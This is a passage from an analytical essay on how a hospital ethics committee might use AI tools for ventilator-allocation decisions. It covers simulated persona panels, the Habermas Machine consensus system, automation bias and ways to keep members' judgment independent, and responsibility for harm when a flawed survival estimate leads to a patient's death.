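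Discussions normally lose some detail, and Wan and colleagues acknowledge that their measure doesn't separate useful condensing from harmful loss. Still, their agents expressed almost all the important facts before the debate began. A committee that uses a simulated panel should therefore read the opening statements as well as the final summary.

Group discussion can also change a model's moral judgments. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) had six models judge moral dilemmas, first alone and then in groups of two or three copies of the same model. After discussion, the models were more willing to accept direct harm to one person for the sake of several others, but their judgments did not change significantly when the harm was indirect. Human groups shift in a similar direction, apparently because they pay more attention to consequences.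 The AI groups seemed instead to give less weight to moral rules or to become more impartial between friends and strangers.

Zohny's nurse and consequentialist personas moved in the opposite direction, from a rule that allows withdrawal to one they interpreted as restricting it, so the effect may not apply to personas with fixed outlooks. But the effect is still a reason not to treat a simulated panel as a small human committee.

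### Personas as stand-ins for people

The hospital chose none of its five committee members for their experience of disability. A disability-rights persona could partly make up for this. In Zohny's first debate, that persona objected that developers had validated the survival scores on people without disabilities, so an existing impairment could make a patient's outlook seem worse than it was. Zohny warns that someone would have to verify this claim. But if the ventilator committee's doctor asked whether the developers had tested their system on enough people with lung disease, she might discover the error that later causes a woman's death.

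The persona's objection is a reason to ask disabled patients about the rule, not a substitute for asking them. A patient could tell the committee that staff on the ward often underestimate her, or that the summary of her views is wrong. She may also disagree with other disabled people, and a persona that gives the committee a single position leaves out such disagreement. She can complain if the hospital ignores her. Zohny asks who decides that a persona is representative, and suggests that experts review the files. The people a persona is meant to represent should review it too.

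Some later projects connect personas more closely to real people. *Agora* (2026) uses personas grounded in human voices to teach people how to find consensus. This avoids the problem because nobody treats the personas' views as a public's decision. *Habermolt* (2026) goes further and has AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf. It argues that using an AI mediator saves a human mediator's time but not the participants', who must still read, write and come back as the discussion develops.

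A patient who is too ill to attend three meetings might reasonably let an AI system present her views, provided that she can read and correct what it writes before the committee relies on it. Committee members cannot justify delegating their part in this way, because they agreed to read and discuss the arguments.

### Drafting a statement that a divided group can accept

The best-known system for finding common ground is the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it mostly with groups of about five people in the United Kingdom. The participants never talk to each other directly. For each question, the procedure runs as follows:

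1. Each participant privately writes a short opinion.
2. A language model drafts many possible group statements.
3. A second model predicts how each participant would rank the drafts, and the software uses these predictions as votes in a simulated election.
4. The participants rank the winners of several such elections, and the top statement goes back to the group.
5. Each participant privately criticises that statement. The system drafts revised versions, the participants rank them, and they finally choose between the original winner and the revised one.

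All this takes about fifteen minutes. In the experiments, 5,734 people considered questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. In one experiment, a member of each group also wrote a statement as a human mediator, with a bonus for winning. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56 per cent of the time, a modest lead over amateurs. Neither side's statements had gone through the criticism stage. Where statements did go through that stage, participants preferred the revised version to the original in about two-thirds of their final choices.

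Groups also became less divided. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the gap between the percentages of members on each side, so a 3–2 split scores 20 points and a 4–1 split scores 60. Agreement rose by about eight points on average. In groups of five, that is equivalent to one person joining the majority in one of every five discussions. The share of unanimous groups rose from 23 to 39 per cent in the first of the three main samples. When people only read each other's opinions, agreement did not change. A trial with 200 people chosen to represent the British population gave similar results.

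An ordinary chatbot may not do as well. A follow-up paper, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), reports that the simulated election contributed most to the statements' popularity. The small model trained to predict people's rankings also did better than a larger general model, although general models have improved a great deal since then. A committee that pastes five opinions into a chatbot and asks for "something we can all accept" skips the simulated election, so it can't assume it will get the same results.

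### What agreement can hide

The system is designed to find statements that people will endorse, but people can endorse a statement that is false or too vague to be useful. The system cannot check facts. If all five committee members wrongly believed that patients with lung disease had an 8 per cent chance of survival, it could draft a well-written statement that repeated the error, and all five might endorse it.

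Some critics object to the goal itself. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Volpe's argument that Habermas never wanted deliberation to be organised around consensus, and Palomo Hernández's argument that the choice of training data, target and voting method already contains a view of what deliberation is for. Tessler and colleagues respond to this kind of worry by saying that a statement can record a disagreement, and that members may endorse it because they think it describes the discussion fairly. This is a good answer for a committee that wants to know where its members stand before it votes, but it is less convincing if the committee treats the statement as the decision.

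The evidence on minorities is mixed. On average, the minority made up 29 per cent of a group. Its opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones, by a measure based on the meaning of the texts, so criticism gave dissenters more influence over the wording. But the number of dissenters tended to fall, as the majority grew in 29 to 32 per cent of discussions and the minority in only 20 to 26 per cent.

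These are also averages, which don't protect any particular group. Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, object that the system's voting rule, the Schulze method, lets a slim majority override everyone else. Suppose a committee of five ranks sixteen drafts from the system. Three members rank first a statement that survival matters more than equal chances, and the other two rank it last. The statement is hardly common ground, but it wins because a majority prefers it to every other draft.

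They propose giving each group of voters a veto in proportion to its size. A group $T$ out of $n$ voters can block a statement if all its members prefer a large enough share of the drafts to it, namely a share greater than

$$1-\frac{|T|}{n}.$$

Two of five members can therefore block a statement if they both prefer at least ten of the sixteen drafts (more than 60 per cent) to it. Here they prefer all fifteen others, so they can block it. One member alone would have to prefer at least thirteen. Chooi and colleagues tested their method on preferences that ChatGPT generated for imaginary people, so nobody yet knows whether real groups would find the results fairer. A small committee can get most of the benefit by letting any two members strike out a draft.

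Summaries written without an election may represent people with minority views less well. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested 18 LLMs on two questions with 1,000 opinions each. An automated judge, which agreed only moderately with human raters, scored how well the summaries represented each person on a scale from 0 to 1. People who thought their view was unusual scored about 0.02 to 0.08 lower, a small gap but in the same direction for every model. Committee members can check a summary of five opinions themselves, but a hospital that summarises 1,000 public comments has to rely on checking samples.

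Suppose the lawyer repeats her objection to the mixed rule, and the AI writes, "Members agreed that the rule should balance saving lives with fairness." She could agree with every word and still think the rule will lead to avoidable deaths. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) recommends judging such tools by the quality of the deliberation rather than by user satisfaction. Each member could check the draft for their strongest objection. If it is missing or sounds weaker than it did in the meeting, the member should add it in their own words.

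### When to use each

A simulated panel is most useful early, while there is still time to investigate objections and change the rule. Under AIMED, the drafting experts could run it on their proposals in the summer. They would pass on the objections that proved sound when checked and the names of any groups the hospital should consult, but not the simulated votes.

A tool for finding common ground should be used after people know the facts. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) points out that the Habermas Machine doesn't inform participants and is meant for people who are already informed. The hospital could use it to help patients' groups propose a guiding value after they have read the problem brief. Tessler and colleagues suggest that a human facilitator could edit the AI's drafts before sharing them. This would also let the facilitator remove claims that nobody made.

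The deciding committee has less need of the system because its five members can talk to each other. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that mediation without direct contact may build less trust and empathy than meeting in person. AIMED would rule it out at this stage anyway. A committee that doesn't follow AIMED could use the system after its members have written down their own views and discussed them. The draft might show that all five accept the survival estimates for most patients but disagree about whether equal chances justify losing lives. They would then know what they still had to discuss before voting on the rule.

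## Keeping the members' judgment independent of the AI's advice

A committee can keep the final vote for its human members and still do whatever the AI recommends. The usual cause is automation bias, or trusting a machine's output too readily. It leads people to accept advice they have reason to doubt, or to overlook what the AI leaves out. For example, the ventilator committee's doctor might accept an estimate that a woman with lung disease has an 8 per cent chance of survival, although similar patients on the ward have done much better. Or the doctor might never consider her lung disease, because the AI's brief doesn't mention it.

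People may accept an AI's answer because checking it takes time, the system is usually right, and a precise figure looks as if an expert has already verified it. People who read the answer before forming their own view also tend to start from it and adjust too little.

People also make the opposite mistake and reject good advice. A nurse who has seen the system make one serious error may ignore its next ten recommendations, even though they are right. The committee should therefore aim to get better at telling good advice from bad, rather than to disagree with the AI more often.

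When five committee members read the same AI brief, they all miss whatever it leaves out, so deciding as a group protects against mistakes less than one might expect. Each member may also take the others' silence as a sign that the figures are sound.

### How following a better judge can make the group worse

Suppose the committee has to settle a factual question before it chooses a rule: are the survival estimates accurate enough for patients with lung disease? Each of the five members has a 70 per cent chance of answering correctly, independently of the others. The chance that at least three of them are right is

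$$\sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}(0.7)^k(0.3)^{5-k}\approx 0.837.$$

Now suppose the AI system answers questions like this correctly 80 per cent of the time. If all five members follow it, the committee is also right 80 per cent of the time. That is worse than if the members had judged separately, even though the AI is more accurate than any one of them. Members who judge separately can often outvote one person's mistake, but they can't outvote the AI's mistake if they all repeat it. Expanding the committee to eleven would raise its accuracy to about 92 per cent if the members judged independently, but leave it at 80 per cent if they all followed the AI.

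The committee can do even better by using the AI's answer after the members have given their own. For example, it could accept any 4–1 or 5–0 majority but follow the AI when the members split 3–2.

| Procedure | Chance of a correct answer |
|---|---|
| Everybody follows the AI | 80.0% |
| Members answer independently and the majority decides | 83.7% |
| Members answer independently and the AI settles 3–2 splits | 88.1% |

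The last procedure works because a 3–2 majority is right only 70 per cent of the time, less often than the AI is. A 4–1 majority is right about 93 per cent of the time, so the AI shouldn't overturn it.

If the AI were more accurate, say right 90 per cent of the time, following it would then beat an independent majority vote. Letting it settle only the 3–2 splits would do even better, at 92.5 per cent, so the members' separate answers would still improve accuracy.

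These figures assume that the question has two possible answers, one of which is correct, that the members are equally good at answering it, and that the members and the AI don't tend to go wrong on the same cases. In a real hospital, the doctor probably knows more about lung disease than the chaplain does. All five members and the AI may also have picked up the same false belief from the same medical articles, which would make the majority less reliable than calculated.

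A majority can be less likely to be right than a single member. If each member had only a 40 per cent chance of being right, perhaps because the question was about statistics and the obvious answer was wrong, the majority would be right just 32 per cent of the time. In that case, the committee should ask a statistician rather than take a vote.

The calculation doesn't carry over directly to questions of value. Nobody can say that the chaplain is right about fairness 70 per cent of the time, because there are no agreed correct answers to score him against. Even if moral questions have correct answers, people with similar training and backgrounds may share moral blind spots. A committee that let the AI settle a 3–2 split between a lottery and a ranking by survival would also hand over the final judgment in the cases where its members disagree most.

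Independence still matters for these questions, but for a different reason. The committee has five members partly to hear objections that one person would miss. If the members all start from the same AI-written account of what is at stake, they may never raise those objections.

### How people respond to moral advice from AI

People may not be wary enough of an AI's advice on moral questions. In *Capable but Amoral?* (Tolmeijer, Christen and colleagues, 2022), participants made ethical decisions with an expert that was either a human or an AI system. The expert only gave advice in some cases and made the decision in others. Participants considered the human expert more morally trustworthy but less capable than the AI, and they accepted the AI's recommendations and decisions more often. They also considered the AI less responsible than the human expert, and assigned some of the responsibility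 to the AI's programmers and sellers.

A chair who asks members whether they trust the AI's moral judgment could therefore get a misleading answer. The lawyer might sincerely say she doesn't, then accept its recommendation because it seems competent.

In a dissertation at the University of Regensburg, Wolff found no meaningful difference in how persuasive human and AI advisers were across four studies. People were more likely to revise an earlier decision if they found the advice helpful, and Wolff suggests that they adopt AI advice partly to save effort. The two sets of results differ on whether people follow an AI more often than a human or just as often, but neither suggests that members will discount moral advice just because it comes from a machine.

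### Groups and individuals with the same AI

These studies do not settle whether discussion makes people more critical. *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) compared 93 people working alone with 92 groups of two or three. Participants read profiles of real criminal defendants and predicted whether each would reoffend within two years. They also saw the prediction of COMPAS, the risk program used in American courts. The groups talked in an online chatroom and had to agree on an answer. Each participant earned 40 cents for a correct answer.

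| | Individuals | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI overall | 60% | 73% |
| Agreed with it when it was right | 63% | 76% |
| Agreed with it when it was wrong | 53% | 68% |
| Gave the correct answer | 55.3% | 57.8% |

Groups followed the AI more often than individuals did, whether it was right or wrong. They gained about as much accuracy from accepting more good advice as they lost from accepting more bad advice, and the small overall difference was not statistically significant. Groups were also no better than individuals at telling good advice from bad. Their rate of agreement with the AI was 8 points higher when it was right than when it was wrong, compared with 10 points for individuals.

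Whether this extra agreement helps depends on how accurate the AI is. If it is right with probability $a$, and people keep agreeing with it at the rates in the table, individuals and groups give the correct answer with probabilities

$$0.63a+0.47(1-a)\quad\text{and}\quad 0.76a+0.32(1-a).$$

Groups do better if the system's accuracy, $a$, is above about 0.54 and worse if it is below. COMPAS was right on 56.7 per cent of the profiles in the main part of the experiment, just above that point. A committee with an accurate system might make better decisions because its members readily agree with it. But that readiness makes decisions worse for any type of patient on whom the system does badly, such as people with lung disease.

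In the chat records, some groups began by saying whether they agreed with the AI, and others cited it to support an opinion they already held. Groups also used it to settle disagreements. One participant wrote, "Well I guess since we can't agree, let's just go with the machine." The rules of the experiment encouraged this, because a group couldn't move on until everybody had chosen the same answer. The ventilator committee decides by majority, so it can reach a decision even when its members disagree.

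Groups had some advantages. Individuals were 14 percentage points less accurate for Black defendants than for white ones, while the gap for groups was 1.8 points. Groups were also more confident than individuals when they correctly rejected the AI's advice. This may matter on a committee, where a member who spots an error must be confident enough to say so.

The participants were online workers who had never met, and most were probably not experts in criminal justice. Doctors and lawyers who know each other may behave differently. Still, the participants had reason to be careful, because COMPAS had been right on only five of the eight practice cases they saw before the main part. Groups still accepted 68 per cent of its wrong predictions, so telling a committee how often its system fails may not be enough.

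By contrast, Natali, Marconi and colleagues (2026) conclude from a small experiment in Milan that teams relied on AI less than individuals did, and that talking to other people improved performance more than the AI did. For *Humans in the Group, Computers in the Coop*, they gave 19 logic puzzles to 22 students who each worked with a simulated AI and to six teams of four who shared one. The AI got the first nine puzzles right, to build trust, and six of the remaining ten wrong.

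The type of question may explain much of the difference. A student who solves a logic puzzle can show the others why the answer must be right, and they no longer need the AI's advice. Nobody can prove that a defendant will reoffend, so a group that disagrees can't settle the question that way. Natali and colleagues also had every student answer alone before seeing the AI's advice or talking to the team, which participants in the COMPAS experiment did not do. The Milan result is tentative because it comes from only six teams. The ventilator committee's moral question is more like the prediction about reoffending than the puzzle, because no member can prove an answer to the others.

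### Discussing a moral question with an AI teammate

The self-driving car experiment in *When Machines Join the Moral Circle* tested how AI affects a moral discussion. It involved 217 students in 93 three-member groups. Thirty-one groups had three students, and the other 62 had two students and an AI system that either supported them and looked for consensus or questioned their ideas. The researchers didn't tell the students about the AI until afterwards, and only about a quarter of those who had worked with one recognised it.

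After ten minutes of discussion, 20.5 per cent of the students changed their choice. The estimated chance of changing was 17 per cent in human groups, 21 per cent with the supportive AI and 30 per cent with the critical one. These differences were not statistically significant, though the estimate for the critical AI was too imprecise to rule out a large effect. Students' initial choices predicted much better whether they would change their minds, and those who had wanted the car to choose at random were the most likely to do so.

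The AI had a clearer effect on how the students argued. With a supportive AI, they gave reasons or qualifications for 86 per cent of their claims, compared with 76 per cent in all-human groups. The critical AI made almost no difference here. Groups with either kind of AI also moved between moral themes less than all-human groups did. They may have stayed focused, or they may have stopped exploring too early.

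A committee that looked only at votes could easily miss an influence like this. Suppose an AI assistant keeps the ventilator discussion on survival and fairness, and nobody mentions the promise the hospital once made to its long-term lung patients. The vote might be the same as it would have been without the AI, but the members would have considered less. The experiment can't show how much people defer to a machine, because most students thought they were talking to a person.

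### Officials who can overrule software

Outside the laboratory, most people who work with algorithmic advice are officials deciding alone. Job centres in Poland used software to sort unemployed people into groups that received different kinds of help, and a member of staff could change the result. Police in Spain use a system called VioGén to estimate the risk that a woman will suffer more violence from a partner or former partner, and officers can raise its estimate. A low rate of overruling the software doesn't by itself prove that these officials are rubber-stamping its advice, though the rate seems a natural measure of their independence.

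Suppose a system is wrong with probability $e$. An official overturns its wrong recommendations with probability $h$ and its right ones with probability $f$. The share of recommendations that the official overturns is

$$e\,h+(1-e)\,f.$$

The share of recommendations that an official overturns does not show how well they catch a system's errors. An official who catches every error of a system that is wrong 2 per cent of the time will overturn 2 per cent of its recommendations. So will an official who catches only a tenth of the errors of a system that is wrong 20 per cent of the time, but 18 per cent of people will then get the wrong result. To tell the two officials apart, somebody has to check a sample of the recommendations they accepted.

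Working conditions also affect how often officials accept the AI's results. If an official must write a page of justification to change a result but can accept it with one click, she may accept results that she doubts. Telling her to think for herself won't correct this, because the fault is in the procedure.

An official's independence is also of little value if she decides badly. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) reports a randomised trial in which a judge decided whether to impose cash bail, a payment defendants must make to go free before trial. Recommendations from a risk-assessment tool did not make the judge's decisions more accurate, but replacing the judge with the tool's score, or with an LLM, would have made the decisions less accurate. So in that court, following the tool more closely would have been a mistake. The study provides little evidence about how a committee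 would have used the same advice, since one judge doesn't have to persuade anybody or break a deadlock.

### Judging before reading the advice

The simplest protection is for members to form an opinion before they see the AI's. Natali and colleagues favour this arrangement, in which the AI gives a second opinion after people have made an initial decision. *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) cites related research by Buçinca and others, which found that individuals accepted bad advice less often when the system's design forced them to think before relying on it.

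Each member of the ventilator committee could receive the possible rules and a page of basic facts. They would write down which rule they favour, their main reason, and what would change their mind. The chair would collect the answers before anyone opened the AI's analysis. If the community representative has already written that she worries about disabled patients, she is more likely to notice that the analysis doesn't mention them.

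Writing down answers before seeing the AI's advice takes longer, and members may become attached to what they wrote. A chaplain who has committed himself to a lottery may defend it against good evidence, so a step meant to stop him from accepting bad advice could lead him to reject sound advice. Keeping the first answers secret until after the discussion would make it easier for him to change his mind. Natali and colleagues had some teams talk before they saw the AI's answer and others afterwards, but six teams are too few to show which order works better.

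The members also can't judge everything before seeing the system's figures, because none of them can estimate survival for hundreds of patients without help. The doctor could instead write down estimates for twenty past patients first, and then compare both sets of figures with what happened. If the doctor's estimates were more accurate for patients with lung disease, the committee would have found the fault in the system. The doctor would have a good reason to rely on the system if its estimates were more accurate for everyone.

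### Offering several options

An AI system can give the committee a shortlist instead of a single recommendation. *When Are Two Lists Better than One?* mathematically analyses this arrangement, in which an algorithm picks a few items from a larger set and a person chooses one of them.

A simple example shows when a shortlist helps. Suppose the hospital wants to know which of ten outside datasets best matches its own patients. The AI's first choice is the best one 60 per cent of the time, and its top three include the best one 90 per cent of the time. If the committee's statistician can pick the best dataset out of the three with probability $r$, the shortlist leads to the right choice with probability $0.9r$. This is better than taking the AI's first choice only if

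$$0.9r>0.6,\quad\text{or}\quad r>\tfrac{2}{3}.$$

The shortlist is worthwhile when a skilled statistician chooses from it, but a tired one may choose worse than the machine would. In one case out of ten, the best dataset isn't on the list, so even a skilled statistician can't pick it.

For moral questions, a list of options also makes members explain their preference, which is why Rivelli relies on competing proposals in AIMED. But a list takes longer to read, and its order can influence the choice. If the AI always puts its preferred rule first or describes it at greater length, members may not seriously consider the others. The chair can shuffle the options and ask for the same amount of text on each.

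### Asking somebody to disagree

Committees have long asked one member to act as devil's advocate and argue against the prevailing view. Chiang and colleagues tested whether an LLM could do this job. Their 2024 experiment had 350 participants in 120 groups, who again predicted whether defendants would reoffend. This time each participant made a prediction alone before seeing the AI's, and each group decided by majority after a discussion.

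The researchers deliberately built a fault into the AI that made the predictions by training it on data that left out Black defendants with fewer than ten previous offences. In tests, its predictions were right 66 per cent of the time overall but only 48 per cent for that group. The ventilator committee has a very similar problem, because its system has learned too little about people with lung disease.

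Some groups had no devil's advocate. The others had one of four versions, which argued against either the AI or the group's majority, and either raised three criticisms at the start or took part throughout the discussion. Only the version that argued against the AI throughout the discussion made groups significantly more accurate, by about 0.14 standard deviations. The evidence for this is thin, because the p value was 0.047, and if four versions with no effect were each tested separately, there would be about a 19 per cent chance that at least one passed the usual threshold of 0.05.

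No version significantly reduced how often groups followed wrong advice. The improvement also came mainly from defendants like those in the training data, so the devil's advocate did not reliably help with the defendants for whom the AI's predictions were worst. Chiang and colleagues suggest this was because they had told the devil's advocate what the AI predicted but nothing about the data behind it. A human dissenter would have the same difficulty. If the nurse has to argue against the survival estimates, she needs to know which patients the developers tested them on to give specific reasons for doubting them.

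The arguing also had social drawbacks. Participants who faced the most successful version rated the usefulness of their teammates' information at 3.8 out of 5, compared with 4.4 in groups without a devil's advocate. They also gave their own performance the lowest ratings of any condition, although their groups were the most accurate. Some got tired of hearing the same objection and decided to ignore it. The experiment used GPT-3.5, an old model. A current LLM would probably argue better, but it might irritate people just as much.

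Chiang and colleagues also cite research showing that dissent persuades people most when the dissenter believes it, and that those who only play the part can worry about being accepted by the group. The chair should therefore look for a member with real doubts before assigning someone to dissent. If the lawyer privately distrusts the estimates, she is the best person to question them. If nobody has doubts, the chair can rotate the role so that no member becomes known as difficult, and give whoever has it an extra hour with the data.

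### Planting errors

Airport X-ray software sometimes adds images of fake weapons to scans of real bags so that managers can check whether security staff are paying attention. A committee could arrange a similar test, in which someone outside the committee changes a figure in an AI brief or removes a warning, then sees whether the members notice.

Planted errors are useful because real ones may be rare, and members who have never seen the AI fail have little reason to keep checking its advice. The simulated AI in the Milan experiment was right nine times in a row before its first mistake, and a good system might be right for months.

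Planting errors has considerable drawbacks. Members may feel tricked, or spend so long hunting for errors that they start rejecting correct figures. Worst of all, somebody might forget to remove a false figure before a real decision. The ventilator committee should plant errors only in practice briefs about past or invented cases, and should tell members in advance that some of those briefs will contain them. People who know they are being tested will probably check more carefully than usual, so the results are likely to overstate how well they normally check.

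A few tests also give only a rough estimate of how often the committee catches errors. If it catches seven planted errors out of ten, a standard 95 per cent confidence interval for its long-run rate runs from about 35 to 93 per cent. A single failure is still informative. If all five members fail to notice that a warning about lung disease has been left out, the chair can find out that evening that each of them expected somebody else to read the appendix.

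### What a chair can measure

Most warning signs need a record that the committee can start keeping at its next meeting.

| What to record | Possible sign of trouble |
|---|---|
| Members' choices before and after reading the AI's advice | Nearly every change is towards the AI, even in cases where it later proves wrong |
| Agreement with the AI on practice cases | Members agree with wrong advice almost as often as with right advice |
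| Which sources members open | Nobody has read the documents behind the brief |
| Corrections to the AI's briefs | Members report none, but an outside check finds several |
| The reasons members write | Whole sentences come from the brief |
| How often votes are split | Disagreement disappears soon after the committee starts using AI |

Each sign can have an innocent explanation. Members may move towards the AI's view because its argument was good, and votes may become less divided because better figures have settled a factual dispute. The sign that is hardest to explain innocently is the committee accepting wrong advice almost as often as right advice. If it accepts nine out of ten correct recommendations and eight out of ten incorrect ones, the quality of the advice is making little difference to its decisions.

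A committee that votes on one rule a year makes too few real decisions for this comparison. It could instead work through twenty past cases over a few afternoons, ten with sound advice and ten with faulty advice. Most of the cases should concern facts that somebody can check, such as whether a summary left out a known side effect. For moral advice, the chair can ask members to state the best objection to the AI's recommendation in their own words and then say why they reject that objection.

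If members seem to be relying too much on the AI's recommendations, the chair can withhold them for the next few cases while still giving members the AI's facts and sources. Members who then disagree more, ask for more documents or raise new objections were probably relying on the recommendations. If nothing changes except that meetings take longer, the chair can bring the recommendations back and look for another cause, perhaps a brief that is too long to read or a senior doctor whom members are reluctant to contradict.

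## Recording the decision and answering for harm

Suppose the ventilator committee adopted the mixed rule, part ranking and part lottery, by four votes to one and kept the minimum survival estimate of 10 per cent. In January, two ventilators are free and three patients need one. Two have estimates of 80 and 60 per cent. The third, a woman with lung disease, has an estimate of 8 per cent, so the rule excludes her and she dies. That spring, a manager finds that patients like her survive on a ventilator about 40 per cent of the time.

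With the right estimate, the woman would have drawn lots with the second patient for the second ventilator. Her chance of surviving would have been

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\times 0.4=0.2.$$

The error took away her one-in-five chance of survival, but she would probably have died anyway, which could defeat a lawsuit. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) explains that in American negligence law a claimant generally has to show, among other things, that the harm would not have happened but for the defendant's carelessness. Some states let families claim for a lost chance of survival, but others don't. If ten patients in the woman's position met the same error, on average two would die because of it, and perhaps none of the ten families could prove that their relative was one of them.

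The committee owes the family its reasons whether or not they could win in court. It also owes future patients an investigation, since lawsuits may never expose this kind of error.

### What each party knew and owed

Suppose an inquiry finds that the developer tested the system on 5,000 past patients, of whom only 30 had the woman's disease. The developer mentioned this deep in the manual. The hospital's purchasing department had the manual but never sent it to the committee, and the AI-written brief left the point out.

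| Party | What they knew or could have found out | What they owed |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | How the 30 patients in its own test had done | A check of the estimates for each major disease, and a prominent warning where data were scarce |
| Hospital | The remark in the manual | Sending it to the committee, and testing the system on the hospital's own records |
| Outside experts who drafted the rule | That the 10 per cent minimum relied on accurate low estimates | Evidence that the low estimates were accurate |
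| Chair | That nobody had checked the estimates by disease | Assigning the check or postponing the vote |
| Members | That the brief didn't describe the test patients | Asking who they were |
| Bedside doctor | That similar patients on the ward had done better | Reporting her doubt before or after applying the rule |

The developer has the weakest excuse. Mistakes about 30 patients in 5,000 barely change a system's overall accuracy, so a developer that checked only that figure would miss them. Looking at the 30 separately would have revealed the fault, because an estimated 8 per cent chance of survival implies two or three survivors among them, whereas about 12 would have lived. In an experiment in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants judged a developer who had skipped evaluations much as they judged one who had ignored the results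 for profit. Knowingly ignoring a bad result seems worse, but a developer may skip an easy test to avoid getting a bad result.

The members are at fault too, because they had months to ask a simple question. The lawyer's vote against the rule doesn't excuse her, because she objected to the lottery and would have kept the 10 per cent minimum.

### The case for sharing responsibility with developers

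Companies that sell medical AI often say that their products only inform doctors. Smith and colleagues quote an IBM consultant who said that Watson for Oncology, which ranked cancer treatments for a patient, made recommendations and did not decide what a doctor should do. On this view, the doctor seems to be the only person responsible if the patient is harmed.

Smith and colleagues call this unjust because it puts the doctor in a dilemma. The company tells her that the system can find things she can't, but also that it makes mistakes and she must check its output. She is at fault if she follows a wrong recommendation or rejects a right one, and when the system is opaque, she can't tell whether a recommendation is right. Her only safe course would be never to use the system, and then no patient would benefit from it.

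They next apply their two conditions for responsibility to the developer. Nobody forces a company to sell the system, so it acts voluntarily. The company may be unable to predict any particular error, but it can foresee that the system will sometimes be wrong and that a busy doctor will sometimes accept the mistake. It therefore shares responsibility for these errors. A "user beware" warning removes some of this responsibility but not all of it, because the company knows that doctors will miss some errors.

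Smith and colleagues give the example of a system that researchers designed to predict deaths from pneumonia but never put into use. It learned that patients with asthma were less likely to die, which was true in the records only because doctors had sent those patients straight to intensive care. A hospital that relied on the prediction might have sent them home. Smith and colleagues would hold the developer and the doctor jointly responsible for a resulting death. A doctor should know that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, and a developer should ask why its system predicts the opposite.

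They propose that before a system goes into use, developers, doctors and hospitals agree on how to judge each party's part in any harm, and perhaps pool their insurance. They considered regulating individual programmers the way the medical profession regulates doctors, but thought it would be nearly impossible to work out whose piece of the software caused a harmful recommendation. In their view, patients should be able to hold the company itself responsible.

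This argument is a better defense for the bedside doctor than for the ventilator committee. She had a few minutes, an estimate on a screen and a rule to follow, while the committee had the summer, a doctor among its members and access to the hospital's records. The committee could have compared the system's estimates with what had happened to past patients without understanding how the system worked.

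### The case that whoever decides must answer

The opposing view is that the clinician in charge should answer for the decision even when some of the advice she received was wrong. Clinicians have always relied on other people's advice, and their job includes weighing it and noticing errors. If she could pass the blame to each adviser, a patient's family would have to pursue the laboratory, the radiologist and the software company separately. When one person is responsible, the family knows whom to ask, and that person has a strong reason to check the advice.

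Smith and colleagues argue that a doctor can be expected to catch only the errors she is able to recognise. They are right about blame, but the patient's family still needs somebody to explain the decision. The doctor can owe them that explanation even if the developer deserves most of the blame.

Health workers seem to hold both views. For *Evaluating accountability, transparency, and bias in AI-assisted healthcare decision-making*, Nouis, Uren and Jariwala (2025) interviewed 28 clinicians, 6 AI developers and 6 administrators at one National Health Service trust in the English West Midlands. Of the 40 participants, 28 thought clinicians should bear primary responsibility for what happens to patients, and 23 thought developers or the institution should share responsibility. At least 11 people must therefore have held both views, which are consistent if "primary" doesn't mean "sole".

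In a study by Nouis and colleagues, one doctor pointed out that their own signature was on the treatment orders and asked how much of the blame for bad AI advice should fall on the developers. A developer wondered whether a triage system that put a patient too far down the queue would count as user error or an algorithm fault, and wanted an agreed way to report such cases. The researchers did not interview patients, and junior staff may have held back in front of senior colleagues in the group discussions. But the interviews suggest that many clinicians accept that they are accountable for their decisions but object to being the only ones held accountable.

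### Moral crumple zones

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) introduces the idea behind Yeung's warning that people who supervise automated systems may be blamed when those systems fail. Elish adds that, unlike a car's crumple zone, which protects the driver, a moral crumple zone protects the technology at the expense of the person nearest to it.

One of her cases is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania in 1979. Workers clearing a blocked pipe accidentally cut off part of the cooling system. The reactor shut down automatically, but a valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The operators thought there was too much water, so they switched off the emergency pumps, and over a third of the uranium core melted. In a headline less than two weeks later, the Los Angeles Times blamed the accident mainly on human error.

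Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse. But the control room had no direct gauge for the water level they needed to know, so they had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full throughout. Managers had kept the reactor running despite weeks of trouble with the same pipe, and had told workers to test valves in a way that saved time and money. Anyone who looks only at the last mistake will miss the earlier decisions that made it likely.

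*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) recounts a more recent case, in which a self-driving Uber test car failed to recognise a woman with a bicycle in 2018 and killed her. Prosecutors charged the safety driver with negligent homicide, although the automated system had missed the woman too. The paper also warns that putting a "human in the loop" can shift liability to users and contractors while suppliers disclaim responsibility for any harm that follows.

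In the hospital, the bedside doctor is most likely to become a moral crumple zone because she told the family there would be no ventilator. Committee members can be in the same position if managers rush them or hide information from them. But Elish's idea doesn't excuse everyone who uses a complicated system. These five members could have asked for the test results, postponed the vote or dropped the 10 per cent minimum, so they had real control over the rule.

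### Whether people blame the machine

A committee can use experiments on blame to anticipate how the public, the courts and its own members are likely to react, but not to determine who deserves blame.

In *Intelligence brings responsibility*, Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023) asked 746 people to read about a driver with an AI assistant that gave warnings. The assistant was either on or off, and the driver either crashed or avoided a crash. Participants rated how responsible the driver and the assistant were, on a scale from −100 to 100. Another 194 people read about a crash involving a warning device without AI. The table gives the change in each rating when the assistant or device was on rather than off.

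| Device and outcome | Driver | Device |
|---|---|---|
| AI assistant, crash | −28 | +47 |
| AI assistant, crash avoided | −43 | +137 |
| Device without AI, crash | −17 | −14 |

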